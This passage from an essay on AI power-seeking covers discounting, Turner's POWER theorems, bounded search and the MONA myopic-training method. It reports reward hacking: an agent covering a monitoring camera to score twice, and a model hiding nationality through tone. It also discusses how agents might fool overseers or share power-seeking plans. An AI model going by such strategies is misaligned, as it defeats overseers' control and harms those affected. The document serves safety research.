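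*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner of this kind, which adds a learned long-term value at the end of a short simulated plan. In one simulated control task, a version that looked nine steps ahead learned faster than one that looked five, but both ended up performing equally well. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove that even an agent that looks only at its next step acts optimally over the whole future if someone gives it perfectly accurate values for where each step leads.

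Real cached values can be badly wrong, though. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) constructs an environment in which every reward is one step further ahead than the planner looks, and the scores the planner uses to judge single steps favour the wrong action. The planner gets no reward, however often it chooses. Cached values also depend on the discount factor the agent learned with. An agent that learned with a γ of 0.8 would value the warehouse at about 4, and would decline it out of habit just as it would after careful thought.

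Now suppose a developer trains an agent without discounting, but in episodes of four steps. If the agent takes the warehouse at the first step, it has three steps left to earn income, so it ends the episode 2 worse off. Training therefore discourages the takeover. In episodes of ten steps, the agent would end up 4 better off, and training would encourage it.

Suppose the developer then deploys the agent trained on four-step episodes for 1,000 steps. If it learned to leave warehouses alone, it will probably keep doing so. But if it learned to add up all the gains it can foresee before the end, it will take the warehouse, because it now has 999 steps to earn the money back. The two agents would behave identically in training. The developer also sets the episode length, so it doesn't grow just because the agent becomes more capable.

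### How steeply people discount

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people to imagine they had won $15 and could take it at once or wait for a larger sum. The median amounts that would make up for waiting were $20 for a month, $50 for a year and $100 for ten years. These imply yearly discount factors of about 0.03, 0.30 and 0.83, so no single γ fits all three answers. People seem very impatient about the near future and much more patient about the distant future, though the questions were hypothetical, the sums were small, and people may have doubted they would be paid in ten years.

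This can make plans inconsistent. A dollar loses 70% of its value over the first year, according to the median answers, and half of the remainder over the next nine. Suppose the value keeps shrinking at that slower rate, and the warehouse pays 1 a year. Its income is then worth about 4 today, so a person with these preferences would not pay 5 for it now. But a payment of 5 next year feels like 1.5 now, and the income after that is worth about 3.7. The same person would therefore plan to buy the warehouse next year, then change their mind when next year came.

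People get around their impatience by committing themselves in advance, for example by setting up automatic pension contributions. A brain-like agent that discounted the future as people do, but could also commit itself in advance, might gain more power than its impatience at any one moment would suggest.

### POWER and the discount factor

The warehouse is one example, and a general claim about power needs some way to average over goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, provided one by defining a quantity they call POWER. Take a state s, and imagine drawing the agent's goal at random, as a reward function R that gives each state a reward. Let V\*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that an agent with that goal could collect starting from s. Then

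POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over all the goals that might come up. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, over which the agent has no control. The factor in front turns a total over many steps into something like an average per step, so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. In words, POWER is how well the agent could do from here, on average, if it might have any of these goals.

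The paper illustrates this with a small graph. From its starting point, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down permanently. Each room has two places, and the agent can move back and forth between them. In the right-hand room, it can also stay in either place indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower place but has to leave the upper one immediately.

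Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward forever, so the shutdown state's POWER is 1/2. In the right-hand room, the agent can settle in the better of two places, so the room's POWER is 2/3.

The POWER of the lower place in the left-hand room depends on the discount factor γ and equals (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). For an extremely impatient agent this is 2/3, the same as in the right-hand room, because the agent can pick the better place for its next step and doesn't mind that it can't stay. As γ approaches 1, POWER falls to 7/12, or about 0.58, because an agent that cares more about the future loses more by being unable to stay.

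The discount factor γ also affects which first move is best. When γ is 0, only the reward in the next state matters to the agent's choice. The entrance to the left-hand room, the entrance to the right-hand room and the shutdown state have rewards drawn from the same distribution, so each is the best choice a third of the time. The agent gains nothing from the extra options in the right-hand room because it would use them only later. It avoids shutdown two-thirds of the time only because two of the three moves lead elsewhere.

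As γ approaches 1, the reward at the entrance stops mattering and the agent heads for the best place to spend the rest of its time. With uniform random rewards, going right is best for about 47% of goals, going left for about 29% and shutting down for about 24%. A longer horizon therefore makes shutdown less attractive, though it is still the best move for many goals in a world this small.

Turner and colleagues prove that, at any discount factor, at least as many goals favour going right as going left. This is because swapping the rewards of the matching places in the two rooms turns any reward function that makes left better into one that makes right better.

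This proof needs one part of the world to contain a copy of another, and real environments rarely match so neatly. The paper has a second theorem that applies much more widely, because it compares only the places where an agent could settle for good. But this theorem covers only agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a γ of 1. It is also the basis for the paper's conclusion that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. That agents with a γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture that Turner and colleagues did not prove. (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extends the results to agents that don't act optimally, and Thorstad doubts that they reveal much about how any particular agent will behave.)

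More POWER isn't always better for an agent's goal, either. In another of the paper's small environments, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first move is best for only a third of random goals and is a detour for the rest.

Researchers have also computed POWER for agents moving through grid mazes. For an impatient agent (γ = 0.01), all the junctions had about the same POWER because each offered several squares to move to next. Corridors had less, and dead ends had the least. For a patient agent (γ = 0.99), most of the POWER was concentrated in a few squares near the middle of the maze. The agent needed at least ten steps to reach a far corner from one junction, but it could reach any square within seven steps from a more central one. An impatient agent had no reason to prefer the central junction. The same pattern appeared in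 an irregular grid of 220 squares.

In these mazes, impatient agents would have been content with many different positions, while patient agents with quite different goals would have valued the same few. Patient agents might therefore compete for those positions, but the evidence is only suggestive because each maze contained a single agent.

### Why a poor model favours a short horizon

So far the agent has known exactly what its actions lead to. A real agent has to learn this, and its mistakes accumulate. If it predicts each step correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts all ten steps of a ten-step plan correctly only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 90%.

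Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with a poor model can do better by planning as if it cared less about the future than it does. They separated the discount factor (γ) used to measure the agent's success from the one the agent uses to plan. They created 1,000 small random problems, each with ten states and two actions, and measured success with a γ of 0.99. For each problem, they built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short samples of experience and tried planning with different values of γ.

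On average, the best planning value was well below 0.99 and rose as the models drew on more data. This also held in almost all the individual problems.

They explain the result as *overfitting*, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. An agent with two actions in each of ten states has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible ways of acting. If it knows the rewards and plans with a γ of 0, it takes the action with the best immediate reward in each state, so only one way of acting can look best, whatever its model predicts. With γ close enough to 1, at least 256 could look best under some model, and errors in the model can lead the agent to the wrong one.

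Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much reward the agent loses. The limit has two parts. The first comes from planning with too small a γ and shrinks to zero as the planning γ approaches the true one. The second comes from errors in the model and grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)², so raising the planning γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100 or more. Four times as much data halves this second part, so the γ that best balances the two rises as the agent gathers data, giving it a longer horizon.

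The same thing happened when the model was accurate but the agent had too little computing power to explore it. In a simulated task in which a robot collects rocks, Jiang and colleagues used a planner that samples possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of samples from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

*HaM-World* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in an agent that plans with a learned model in simulated control tasks and normally looks 6 steps ahead. On four tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was between 8.8% and 85.8% worse than at 6, and planning took more than three times as long.

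If the model is accurate and the agent has enough computing power, planning with too short a horizon only risks losing reward. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* investigates which features of a problem limit this loss. Even under these conditions, a slightly longer horizon isn't always better. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with a reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a large loss on the third. Only planning all the way to the end is guaranteed to do at least as well as planning over any shorter horizon.

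These results suggest that an agent can look impatient when it is only uncertain. Suppose an agent's true discount factor γ is 0.99, which makes the warehouse's income worth 99 to it, but it plans with a γ of 0.6 because its model is poor. It then values the income at 1.5 and declines the warehouse. As its model improves, the best γ for planning rises, and the agent takes the warehouse once it plans with a γ above 5/6. Someone who had watched it decline warehouses for years might have concluded that it didn't want them.

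### Training agents to be short-sighted

Some researchers want to use short horizons as a safety measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) discusses *myopic* agents, which maximize only their immediate reward, and suggests they might be less prone to harmful behavior that takes several steps to produce a reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If its designers gave it the wrong attitude to some event in the far future, the mistake would not immediately affect its behavior.

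The obvious drawback is that a short-sighted agent is bad at anything that takes a long time. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tried to solve this with a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. The agent learns only from the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent chooses the action that maximises

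immediate reward + approval

and later rewards have no influence on how training changes that choice. In the warehouse example, approval takes the place of the cached value. The agent learns to take the warehouse if the overseer's approval is worth more than 5. If the overseer sees no point in having a warehouse, the agent only experiences the cost.

The researchers tested MONA on *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write very easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training, but its code did better on tests it hadn't written.

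In the second experiment, a language model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and it performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

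The third experiment comes closest to power-seeking, because the agent could disable its own supervision. In a small grid world, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. If it first pushed a box in front of the camera, it could get a second box into the hole and score twice. As in the warehouse, the agent had to make extra moves at the start to gain more later. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from data that the original team released. The agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it never cheated and did what the designers wanted 99.9% of the time.

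In those results, approval came from an ideal overseer, a program that already contained the intended solution. Heath replaced it with a simple model that had learned from examples what to approve. The best version still never cheated, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails that often has little chance to cheat. The training runs were very short and Heath ran most settings only once, so it isn't clear whether longer training would have produced a useful agent or a cheating one.

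The overseer must also judge a step by how it looks in advance. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The agent quickly learned to hide the nationality again. The reward now depended on real-world results, which gave the agent an incentive to manipulate them.

MONA sacrifices some capability even when it works, because an agent that learns only plans its overseer can appreciate will miss good plans that the overseer can't. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing such a move. They did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. The loss of capability gives developers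 a reason to avoid MONA as they build agents for longer tasks.

A myopically trained agent could still seek power in several ways. It could use a route that pays off within a single step, which MONA does nothing to prevent. It could mislead the overseer into approving a harmful step, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that a highly powerful agent could exploit approval. Or it could have long-term aims that this training didn't give it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one small piece of text at a time and yet write coherent paragraphs, so training on single steps can produce behavior that is coherent over many steps.

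The protection also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one line of a conversation, an agent can't do much within it. If a step is writing and running a whole program, the agent could take over the warehouse, collect the income and hide the evidence before its overseer next evaluated it. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which the agent could do unacceptable damage. A more capable agent can do more damage in a step of the same size, so developers would have to shorten the steps as agents improve to keep the same protection.

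## How limited search leaves strategies unfound

An agent can care about the distant future and understand exactly how warehouses work, yet never find a plan for acquiring one, because it has too many possible courses of action to check them all.

In chess, the number of possible move sequences grows quickly as a player looks further ahead. A player usually has about thirty moves to choose from, and the opponent has about thirty replies to each, so looking d moves ahead means comparing about 30ᵈ sequences.

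| Moves ahead | Sequences | Time to check them at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | About a week |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

A chess player has about thirty possible moves each turn, so a computer a thousand times faster would search only about two moves further in the same time. In daily life, a person has far more than thirty options. Every agent therefore ignores nearly all of its options, and people seem to ignore more than machines do. According to *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), researchers believe that expert players of chess and Go search far fewer positions than AI systems. How an agent decides what to ignore determines which strategies it misses.

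### Stopping at a loss

People can save effort by no longer thinking about a plan as soon as something bad happens in it. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people do this by giving 46 volunteers a planning game for real money. The screen showed six boxes, and from each box two buttons led to two other boxes. Each move won the player 20 or 140 pence, or lost them 20 pence or a large amount. The players first learned the map until they could reliably get from one box to another. In each round, they started in a random box, were told how many moves they had, from two to eight, and tried to finish with as much money as possible. The number of possible sequences rose from 4 with two moves to 256 with eight.

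The large loss was 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. In the 140 group, players could ignore everything beyond a large loss without losing money, because there was always an equally good route that avoided it. This shortcut cost money in the other groups, most of all in the 70 group, where the gains after a large loss often exceeded it. Players who adjusted their thinking to the stakes would have used the shortcut less in the 70 group.

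Players in all three groups were about equally likely to stop thinking ahead at a large loss, and they gave up more income the more costly the shortcut was. Huys and colleagues inferred this by comparing models of how the players chose. A model in which players followed every sequence to its end predicted 77% of their choices, while the best model predicted 91%. In the best model, players might stop thinking at any point but had a separate chance of stopping after a large loss, and they were also drawn to boxes that had usually been profitable. For 40 of the 46 players, the estimated chance of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. A model based purely on habit did much worse than models that included planning.

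The players might simply have hated losing money. Huys and colleagues checked this and found that players did weigh large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but that pruning still improved the predictions once the model allowed for this. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, repeated the 140-pence version with 61 people and found pruning again. This time, though, players seemed to weigh the large gain about three times as heavily as the large loss. The two studies therefore disagree about how much people mind losses and agree that people stop thinking at them. (Faulkner and colleagues caution that the game makes it hard to separate pruning from a taste for risk.)

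In that second study, healthy players stopped looking ahead at a large loss roughly 60% of the time. Suppose Bob does the same, and he is considering a move that loses 100 but leads straight to another that gains 140. Together the moves gain 40. But Bob looks past the loss only 40% of the time, so on average he counts the 140 as 56, and the path seems to him to be worth −44. He turns down a good plan without being impatient or especially afraid of losses.

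Many routes to power begin with a loss or the risk of one. A founder gives up a salary, a plotter risks prison, and the agent that wants a warehouse has to pay 5 units before it earns anything. If a planner drops a plan at that point, it never learns what the plan would have gained. This is an inference from a game with six boxes and small sums, and nobody has tested it on plans for gaining power, but it fits Byrnes's account of the brain, in which a thought that the brain rates as bad disappears and another replaces it.

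The same data also limit this inference. In short problems, players would accept a large loss on the first move when it led to a larger gain. They tended to avoid the same loss when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. So limited search hides a sacrifice in the middle of a long plan better than one at the start of a short plan. Small losses seldom deterred players. When a loss of 20 led to a box from which they could collect a large reward, they accepted it 90% of the time. Limited search may therefore find a plan with a small loss at each step but miss one with a single large loss, even if the total loss is the same.

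Players also moved to that box about 40% of the time when they had only one move left and could no longer collect the reward. They paid 20 pence to get there when the other button would have earned them 20 pence. Past rewards had made the position attractive in itself, just as they can make people value money for its own sake.

### How far ahead people look

Planning depth is hard to measure because people can't easily report it and most laboratory games are too simple to need much planning. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a larger version of noughts and crosses, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game takes a minute to learn but has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

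Researchers built a model that plays roughly as people do. It gives each position a quick score by counting patterns such as three pieces in a row, explores the most promising continuations first, and drops those with low scores. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as an inattentive person would. They adjusted the model until its moves matched those of a particular player, then measured how many moves ahead its main line of play extended.

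The best match was a depth of 4 to 6 moves. Thirty people who played over five sessions planned about a quarter of a move deeper with each session, or about one move deeper in all. The researchers found a similar gain in 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first hundred games. The laboratory players' ratings rose by about 90 points on the chess rating scale. The researchers attribute 46 of those points to overlooking fewer patterns and 36 to deeper planning, while the players became very slightly worse at scoring positions.

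The estimated depth of 4 to 6 is probably too high. It exceeds players' own reports and the results of earlier studies, and the model plans its later moves only loosely. The estimate fell when the researchers let the model stop searching once its decision was unlikely to change. Estimated depth still increased with practice under a range of assumptions about when people stop searching.

Beginners look less far ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people play games they have never seen before, using 121 board games invented by changing the size of the board, the number of pieces in a row, or the rules for winning. In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games against each other, once each. In 37 of 41 games, a model that looked one step ahead predicted their moves better than either random choice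 or a model of expert play that looked about five steps ahead. It did less well in tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and in some games where completing a row meant losing. Models that looked further ahead also caught up towards the end of a game, when fewer moves were left to consider.

Someone trying to gain power in a way nobody has tried is like a person playing a new game. If people in that position look only one step ahead, they will usually miss a plan that needs five. The evidence comes from board games, though, and people may well think harder when more is at stake.

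Agents that look one step ahead also find more strategies than one might expect. The beginners favoured squares that extended their own rows or blocked their opponent's, so their moves weren't random. Quick scoring of this kind can partly replace search, as a cached value did for the agent that looked one step ahead to owning a warehouse.

### Which options come to mind

A planner can only evaluate the options it thinks of. Bob could eat thousands of things for dinner but will probably consider about three. In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (2021), Morris, Phillips and colleagues argue that cached values determine which options come to mind, and that people then choose among those options by planning.

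In one experiment, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards they listed every dish that had crossed their minds, including those they rejected at once, and rated each for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the situation.

People rated 66% of the dishes that came to mind above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. Their ratings for suitability were much more mixed, with 49% above the midpoint and 33% below. But they rated 85% of the dishes they finally chose as suitable and only about 3% as unsuitable. They thought of their favourites first, then used what they knew about their teeth to choose among them.

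A further experiment removed the link between the two kinds of value. People learned that each month was worth between 1 and 12 points, assigned at random. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, and the researchers told them that the points were irrelevant to this task. Months with high point values still came to mind more often, but once a month had come to mind, its points had no clear effect on whether people chose it. The effect on what came to mind was modest, and it did not appear clearly in a version where every month lost points. The months with the lowest values also came to mind slightly more often than expected, perhaps because extremes are memorable.

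Morris and colleagues used a simulation to show why an agent might work this way. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Evaluating an action takes 1 unit and carrying one out takes 25. If the agent evaluates everything, it can carry out one excellent action. If it relies on cached values alone, it can carry out 41 actions of uncertain quality. If it evaluates five candidates each time, it can carry out 34 fairly good ones. When the cached values were an imperfect guide, the agents did best by considering between 2 and 12 of the 1,000 actions.

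A short list drawn up in this way leaves out actions that have no good record. A strategy that the agent has never tried has no record, so it has to come to mind some other way, such as through a memory of something similar. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research on many kinds of thinking and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. This filter therefore hides unusual routes to power such as a coup, which is neither likely nor generally valuable, but keeps ordinary ones such as earning money in view. Earning money has helped with so many things before that it should come to mind even for problems where it is no use.

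### Acts that people treat as impossible

Morality also seems to affect which options people consider. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) describes an experiment on this by Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman. Participants read about people with a problem and judged whether various solutions were possible. Some solutions were immoral, such as mugging someone, and some broke the laws of physics, such as turning a hat into a candy bar. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the other half had to wait at least that long.

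Participants who had time to think called about a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, compared with up to half for those in a hurry. Phillips's summary in TheScienceBreaker, *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible*, gives a figure of almost 40% under time pressure for immoral and irrational acts together, and no real difference for ordinary acts such as taking a taxi. *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) replicated the main effect in a preregistered study. Phillips and Paul Bloom found that children aged three to five judge stealing to be impossible without magic.

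Cushman suggests that it is useful not to consider some acts at all, because an act may become tempting once a person admits that it is possible. This would explain why Bob walks past his neighbour's unlocked car without feeling tempted to take it. The option doesn't occur to him, so he doesn't weigh getting home early against his neighbour's anger.

The experiment doesn't quite prove this. The participants judged acts the researchers described, so they were already thinking of a mugging when they called it impossible. Morris and colleagues measured what came to mind unprompted, but their participants were choosing dinners and months, with no temptation to commit a crime. The two lines of research fit together well, but the inference that people don't think of acts they hastily call impossible still needs a direct test.

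### Unwilling or unable

Byrnes rejects the argument that a brain-like AI might rarely think of immoral strategies because people rarely do. He agrees that people seldom work hard at inventing deceptive or hostile plans and giving them fair consideration, but he attributes this to motivation. Almost everyone very much wants to fit into their culture and not do anything weird, and in many settings the culture frowns on elaborate deception. He doesn't expect powerful AI systems to share this desire. He thinks a competent AI that wanted something other agents didn't want it to have would look for deceptive ways to get it, although it might not find a good one.

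A rival explanation is that deception usually fails because people have had a long time to learn how to detect and punish it. On this account, people avoid deception out of self-interest and start deceiving when it begins to work. Students who had never paid anyone to write an essay began handing in essays by ChatGPT, which suggests that at least some honesty depends on how easy it is to cheat. But many students tolerate classmates who cheat on homework because it is a mild offence, so Byrnes could say that these students were still fitting in.

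The experiments with time limits support Byrnes on one point. People who had a moment to think accepted that about three-quarters of the immoral acts were possible. They could conceive of a mugging, and a second or two of thought removed much of the barrier. If AI systems missed deceptive strategies only because of a barrier like this, they would find them with a little more thinking.

Yet motivation and search are harder to separate than Byrnes's contrast implies. An act that has felt bad for years has a low cached value and seldom comes to mind. Bob can therefore be unwilling to steal without ever having decided against it, because his concern for other people has shaped which actions he considers.

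An AI system could have a similar filter, but which plans it screened out would depend on what training had rewarded. A system that had learned to dislike harming people might do ordinary work for years without thinking of a harmful plan. But deceptive plans would be among the first considered by a system that had often been rewarded for successful deception, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect a ruthless agent to overlook them. Even the well-meaning system would lose the filter's protection once someone suggested a harmful plan, and would then have to reject the plan on its merits.

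### Planning in larger steps

The numbers for chess apply to a planner who thinks in single moves, but Bob can plan in larger units, as he does when he chooses between whole routes across town. The units can also be abstract. If he wants a car, he thinks "get money, then buy one". With thirty options at each step, this two-step plan is one of only 900. He could not find the same plan by searching through sequences of individual actions covering two years of saving.

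In experiments too, measured planning depth depends on the unit counted. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), people traced a path through a grid to collect gems without passing through the same point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solved some of the puzzles and led to a dead end in others. The researchers measured depth by how many gems a person planned to collect, from one to eight, rather than by how many points the path crossed, so someone who plans five gems ahead may be planning many more than five moves.

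Dividing a plan into parts also reduces the work of filling in the details. Suppose a plan takes twelve actions with four options each. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, ways of carrying it out. If Bob can divide it into three parts of four actions and solve each part separately, he has to check only 3 × 4⁴, or 768, combinations. This works as long as the parts don't interfere with each other. For example, the way he earns the money can't make him lose his driving licence.

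People do divide plans in this way. Faulkner and colleagues describe an earlier study with the six-box game, in which healthy players broke sequences of more than three moves into shorter ones. They also reused solutions they remembered instead of searching again each time.

Reusing solutions helps most with problems that keep coming up. For example, Bob needs money for a car, a holiday and a new roof. Once he has worked out how to get it, he can use that solution as a single step in any later plan. Planning in larger steps therefore shortens convergent strategies the most, provided the agent has already learned how to carry them out.

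Planning in larger steps may also get an agent past a loss that would otherwise have stopped it. If Bob thinks of paying 100 and earning 140 as two moves, he may stop after the first. If he thinks of them as a single step called "investing", he sees only a gain of 40. No experiment described here tested this directly, but the pruning model implies it. The model also implies that dividing a plan in the wrong place can hide its value. If a six-move plan has its big loss on the third move and its big gain on the fourth, a planner who divides it in the middle will see the first half as a pure loss.

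A step in an abstract plan can be easy to name but very hard to do. "Take control of the army, then announce the new government" is just as short as "get money, then buy a car". Bob knows how to get money because he has a job, but he doesn't know how to take control of an army. To find out, he would need another search, with the same explosion of possibilities and probably several large losses. So larger steps make a plan easy to find only when the agent can already perform them.

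### Strategies that are already known

Experts often rely on memory when they appear to be searching. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) describes a theory in which chess players store typical arrangements of pieces together with moves that usually suit them. Small arrangements have three or four pieces, and larger ones have slots for details that vary. When a player recognises an arrangement, a good move comes to mind without much calculation.

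Memory and search can support each other. Van Opheusden and colleagues found that stronger players of their game were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter for judging a position. They suggest that these players take in a position faster, which leaves time to examine more positions and so plan more deeply.

Most people learn that money is useful from their parents and from growing up around banks, job advertisements and advice about saving. They learn in the same way to befriend powerful people, keep their options open and avoid getting caught. Many people have tried such strategies over thousands of years, and later generations have inherited the results without repeating the search. A language model picks up the same strategies from human writing. The premise that finding a convergent strategy takes deep or wide search is therefore false for such an agent when the strategy is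 well known, as it is when the strategy is a habit.

But if a strategy is well known, potential victims know it too. Banks expect robbers, tax offices expect false accounts, and governments watch their generals. An agent that copies a past plan for gaining power will often meet defences that people built in response to that plan. Old strategies can still do harm, since people continue to commit fraud and stage coups, and an AI system may be able to carry out a familiar plan faster or with fewer resources than its defenders expect. But an agent looking for an unguarded route will more often need a new one, and so will need to search.

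### Strategies that stay hidden

An agent with limited search is most likely to miss strategies that are new, take many steps and bring losses before gains. It can't recall a new strategy, and the steps have no record of success to bring them to mind. If the strategy is long, the agent has to make many correct choices before anything confirms that it is on the right track. Early losses give it reasons to stop searching before it finds the later gain.

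These difficulties multiply. Suppose a plan has five unfamiliar steps, and the right option comes to mind one time in ten at each. The plan also includes two large losses, and the agent keeps planning past each one 40% of the time. The chance that it thinks the whole plan through on one attempt is 0.1⁵ × 0.4², or about 1 in 625,000. If it made one attempt a day for ten years, it would have about a 0.6% chance of finding the plan.

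If the agent could look past the losses but improved in no other way, its chance of finding the plan over ten years would be only about 3.6%. If it could also group the five steps into two familiar ones, each of which came to mind one time in ten, it would almost certainly find the plan within a year. The numbers are invented and the calculation assumes independent attempts, but the example shows that no single limit accounts for the protection.

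The protection also depends on every agent searching alone. If a million agents each made one attempt, the chance that at least one would find the plan would be about 80%. That agent could then describe it to the others, who would only have to remember it.

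## Whether power-seeking requires an optimal agent

Alexander Turner and colleagues' theorems linking power to most goals are about agents that always find the best course of action. An agent that looks three steps ahead and considers five options out of thousands will not always find it. If only perfect choosers tended to seek power, the theorems would have little to do with Bob or with any AI system that people could build. Turner at first thought the argument required perfect choice, but he later concluded that a much weaker condition is enough.

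### One fruit or two

In Turner's example, a robot gets a cherry if it goes left and can choose an apple or a banana if it goes right. Going right stands for gaining power because it leads to more possible outcomes.

Suppose the robot values one fruit at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. There are six ways to assign these values. A robot that always takes the best fruit goes left in the two cases where the cherry is worth 10 and right in the other four.

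Swapping values gives the same result. For any goal that sends the robot left, swapping the values of the cherry and the apple makes the robot go right for the apple, and swapping the values of the cherry and the banana makes it go right for the banana. Each goal that sends the robot left therefore produces two goals that send it right, and no two left-going goals produce the same right-going goal.

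This argument requires *retargetability*, which means that changing the robot's goal changes which outcome it brings about. The robot doesn't have to pick the best fruit. A *satisficer*, which accepts any option above a threshold, is also retargetable. For example, the robot might pick at random among the fruits worth at least some minimum.

| Minimum value it accepts | Cases favouring apple or banana | Ties | Cases favouring cherry |
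|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

With a minimum of 7, the satisficer accepts only the best fruit and behaves like a maximiser. With a minimum of 3, it accepts two fruits. If the cherry is one of them, it is equally likely to go left or right, and if not, it always goes right. Its chance of going right, averaged over the six cases, is two-thirds whatever the minimum. So a lower minimum doesn't make the robot less likely, on average, to choose the larger set, even if it never builds a maximiser to work for it.

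*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a general result that doesn't assume an optimal agent. Let A be the outcomes an agent can reach without gaining power, and B the outcomes it can reach by gaining power. A decision rule is *n-retargetable* from A to B if every goal that makes the agent favour A has n rearrangements that make it favour B, and no two goals share any of these rearrangements. Then, among all the rearrangements of any goal, at least n times as many make the agent favour B as make it favour A.

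For many decision rules, n is the number of *copies* of A that B contains, where a copy is what results from swapping the outcomes in A for others in B. The apple and the banana are two copies of the cherry, so n is 2. (Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the cases strictly favour the larger set for a satisficer with a minimum of 3, but their own figures show two cases out of six and four ties, as in the table. The theorem still holds, because no case favours the cherry.)

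### Which decision rules the theorem covers

Besides maximisers and satisficers, the theorem covers agents that choose noisily, taking better options more often than worse ones. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's value and T is the amount of noise. If T is 1, a robot that values the cherry at 10 and the apple at 5 takes the cherry about 99.3% of the time.

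The theorem also covers agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and agents that pick at random from, say, the top tenth of their options. It covers an agent that tries to do as badly as possible too, since most ways of doing badly may also require gaining power first. In general, it applies to any decision rule that depends only on how good each option is expected to be.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left, whatever the fruits are worth. Turner also makes an exception for systems that copy people, because they do roughly what those people did and nobody can redirect them by swapping the values of outcomes. He thinks such a system is much less likely to be catastrophic, though it may be unable to do a backflip if the people it copies can't. The theorem also doesn't apply to a learner that never finds the relevant options, like the one looking for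 chocolate among a trillion actions. Developers who know a great deal about the goals they will specify may be able to rule out most of the dangerous variants in advance.

Habits need not be another exception, even though they resist a new goal, because the learning that produced them could have followed a different one. If Bob had spent months walking to the gym instead of walking home, he would have learned different turns. Turner and Tadepalli apply retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the agent it produces. An agent that runs on habit can therefore be hard to redirect today and still come from a process that, for most rewards, would have given it habits of gaining power. This holds only if training would have found routes to power.

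### The plans an agent knows

Turner suggests modelling a bounded agent as one that knows how to bring about only some of the outcomes within its reach and chooses among those. The theorem then applies to the plans it knows. If its power-seeking plans contain copies of its other plans, most variants of its goal favour seeking power.

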